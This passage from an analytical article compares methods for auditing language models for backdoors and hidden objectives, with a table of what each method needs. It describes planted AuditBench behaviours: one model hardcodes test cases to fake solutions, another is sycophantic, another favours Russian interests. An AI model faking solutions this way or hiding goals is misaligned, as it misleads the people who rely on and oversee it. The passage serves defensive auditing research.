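None of the AuditBench tools works from the weights alone. Khilar's score is used to find a word that the suspect model treats unusually, but many hidden objectives don't depend on a particular word. One AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic as the number of turns in a conversation grows, and another hardcodes test cases when a problem has no real solution. Fine-tuning must still have changed the weights, but the change could be spread over thousands of ordinary tokens, none of which stands out in comparison with the clean fine-tunes.

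Reading the payload from the weight difference looks more promising, because an objective can have a characteristic vocabulary even when its condition doesn't. "Russia" might rank highly for the model that favours Russian interests, but the word alone wouldn't show what the model had learned about Russia, as with "chocolate" in Diff Mining's list. Faked solutions to programming problems might not have a characteristic word.

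No published study appears to have identified a hidden objective from weights alone. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested their weight-based readouts only on backdoors with triggers, although two of the triggers were topics rather than phrases. Kundu's sycophantic models are the closest case, but they agreed with the user openly, and the agent knew what to look for. AuditBench would allow a direct test because its models and their base model are public.

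### What each approach needs

| Approach | Base model | Guess at the behaviour | Text | Runs the suspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khilar | Yes, and clean fine-tunes | No | Short openings, for the base only | No |
| Weight difference read through the J++-lens | Yes | No | Generic text, for the base only | No |
| Diff Mining | Yes | No | Generic text | Yes |
| Trigger inversion | No | Yes, or a search over payloads | Ordinary prompts | Yes, usually with gradients |
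| BAIT | No | Only that the payload is fixed | 20 ordinary prompts | Yes, for output probabilities |
| Microsoft's scanner | No | For the final check | Ordinary prompts | Yes, with access to attention |
| Defection probes | No | Yes | Contrasting pairs, and prompts with the trigger | Yes, with access to activations |
| AuditBench agent, chat only | No | No | Prompts that the agent writes | Yes |

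If a company offers its model only through an API, the auditor can chat with it, and can use BAIT if the API returns token probabilities. Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files, as The Hacker News notes, but not the base model's. The weight-based methods in the table need both.

Khilar argues for weight-only methods on the grounds that running a suspect model means executing software the auditor doesn't trust. But a language model without tools mostly just generates text, which is fairly safe on an isolated computer. The model file may be a greater risk. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can hide malware in model files, where it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Reading the weights also requires opening the file, so both kinds of audit need a malware scan first.
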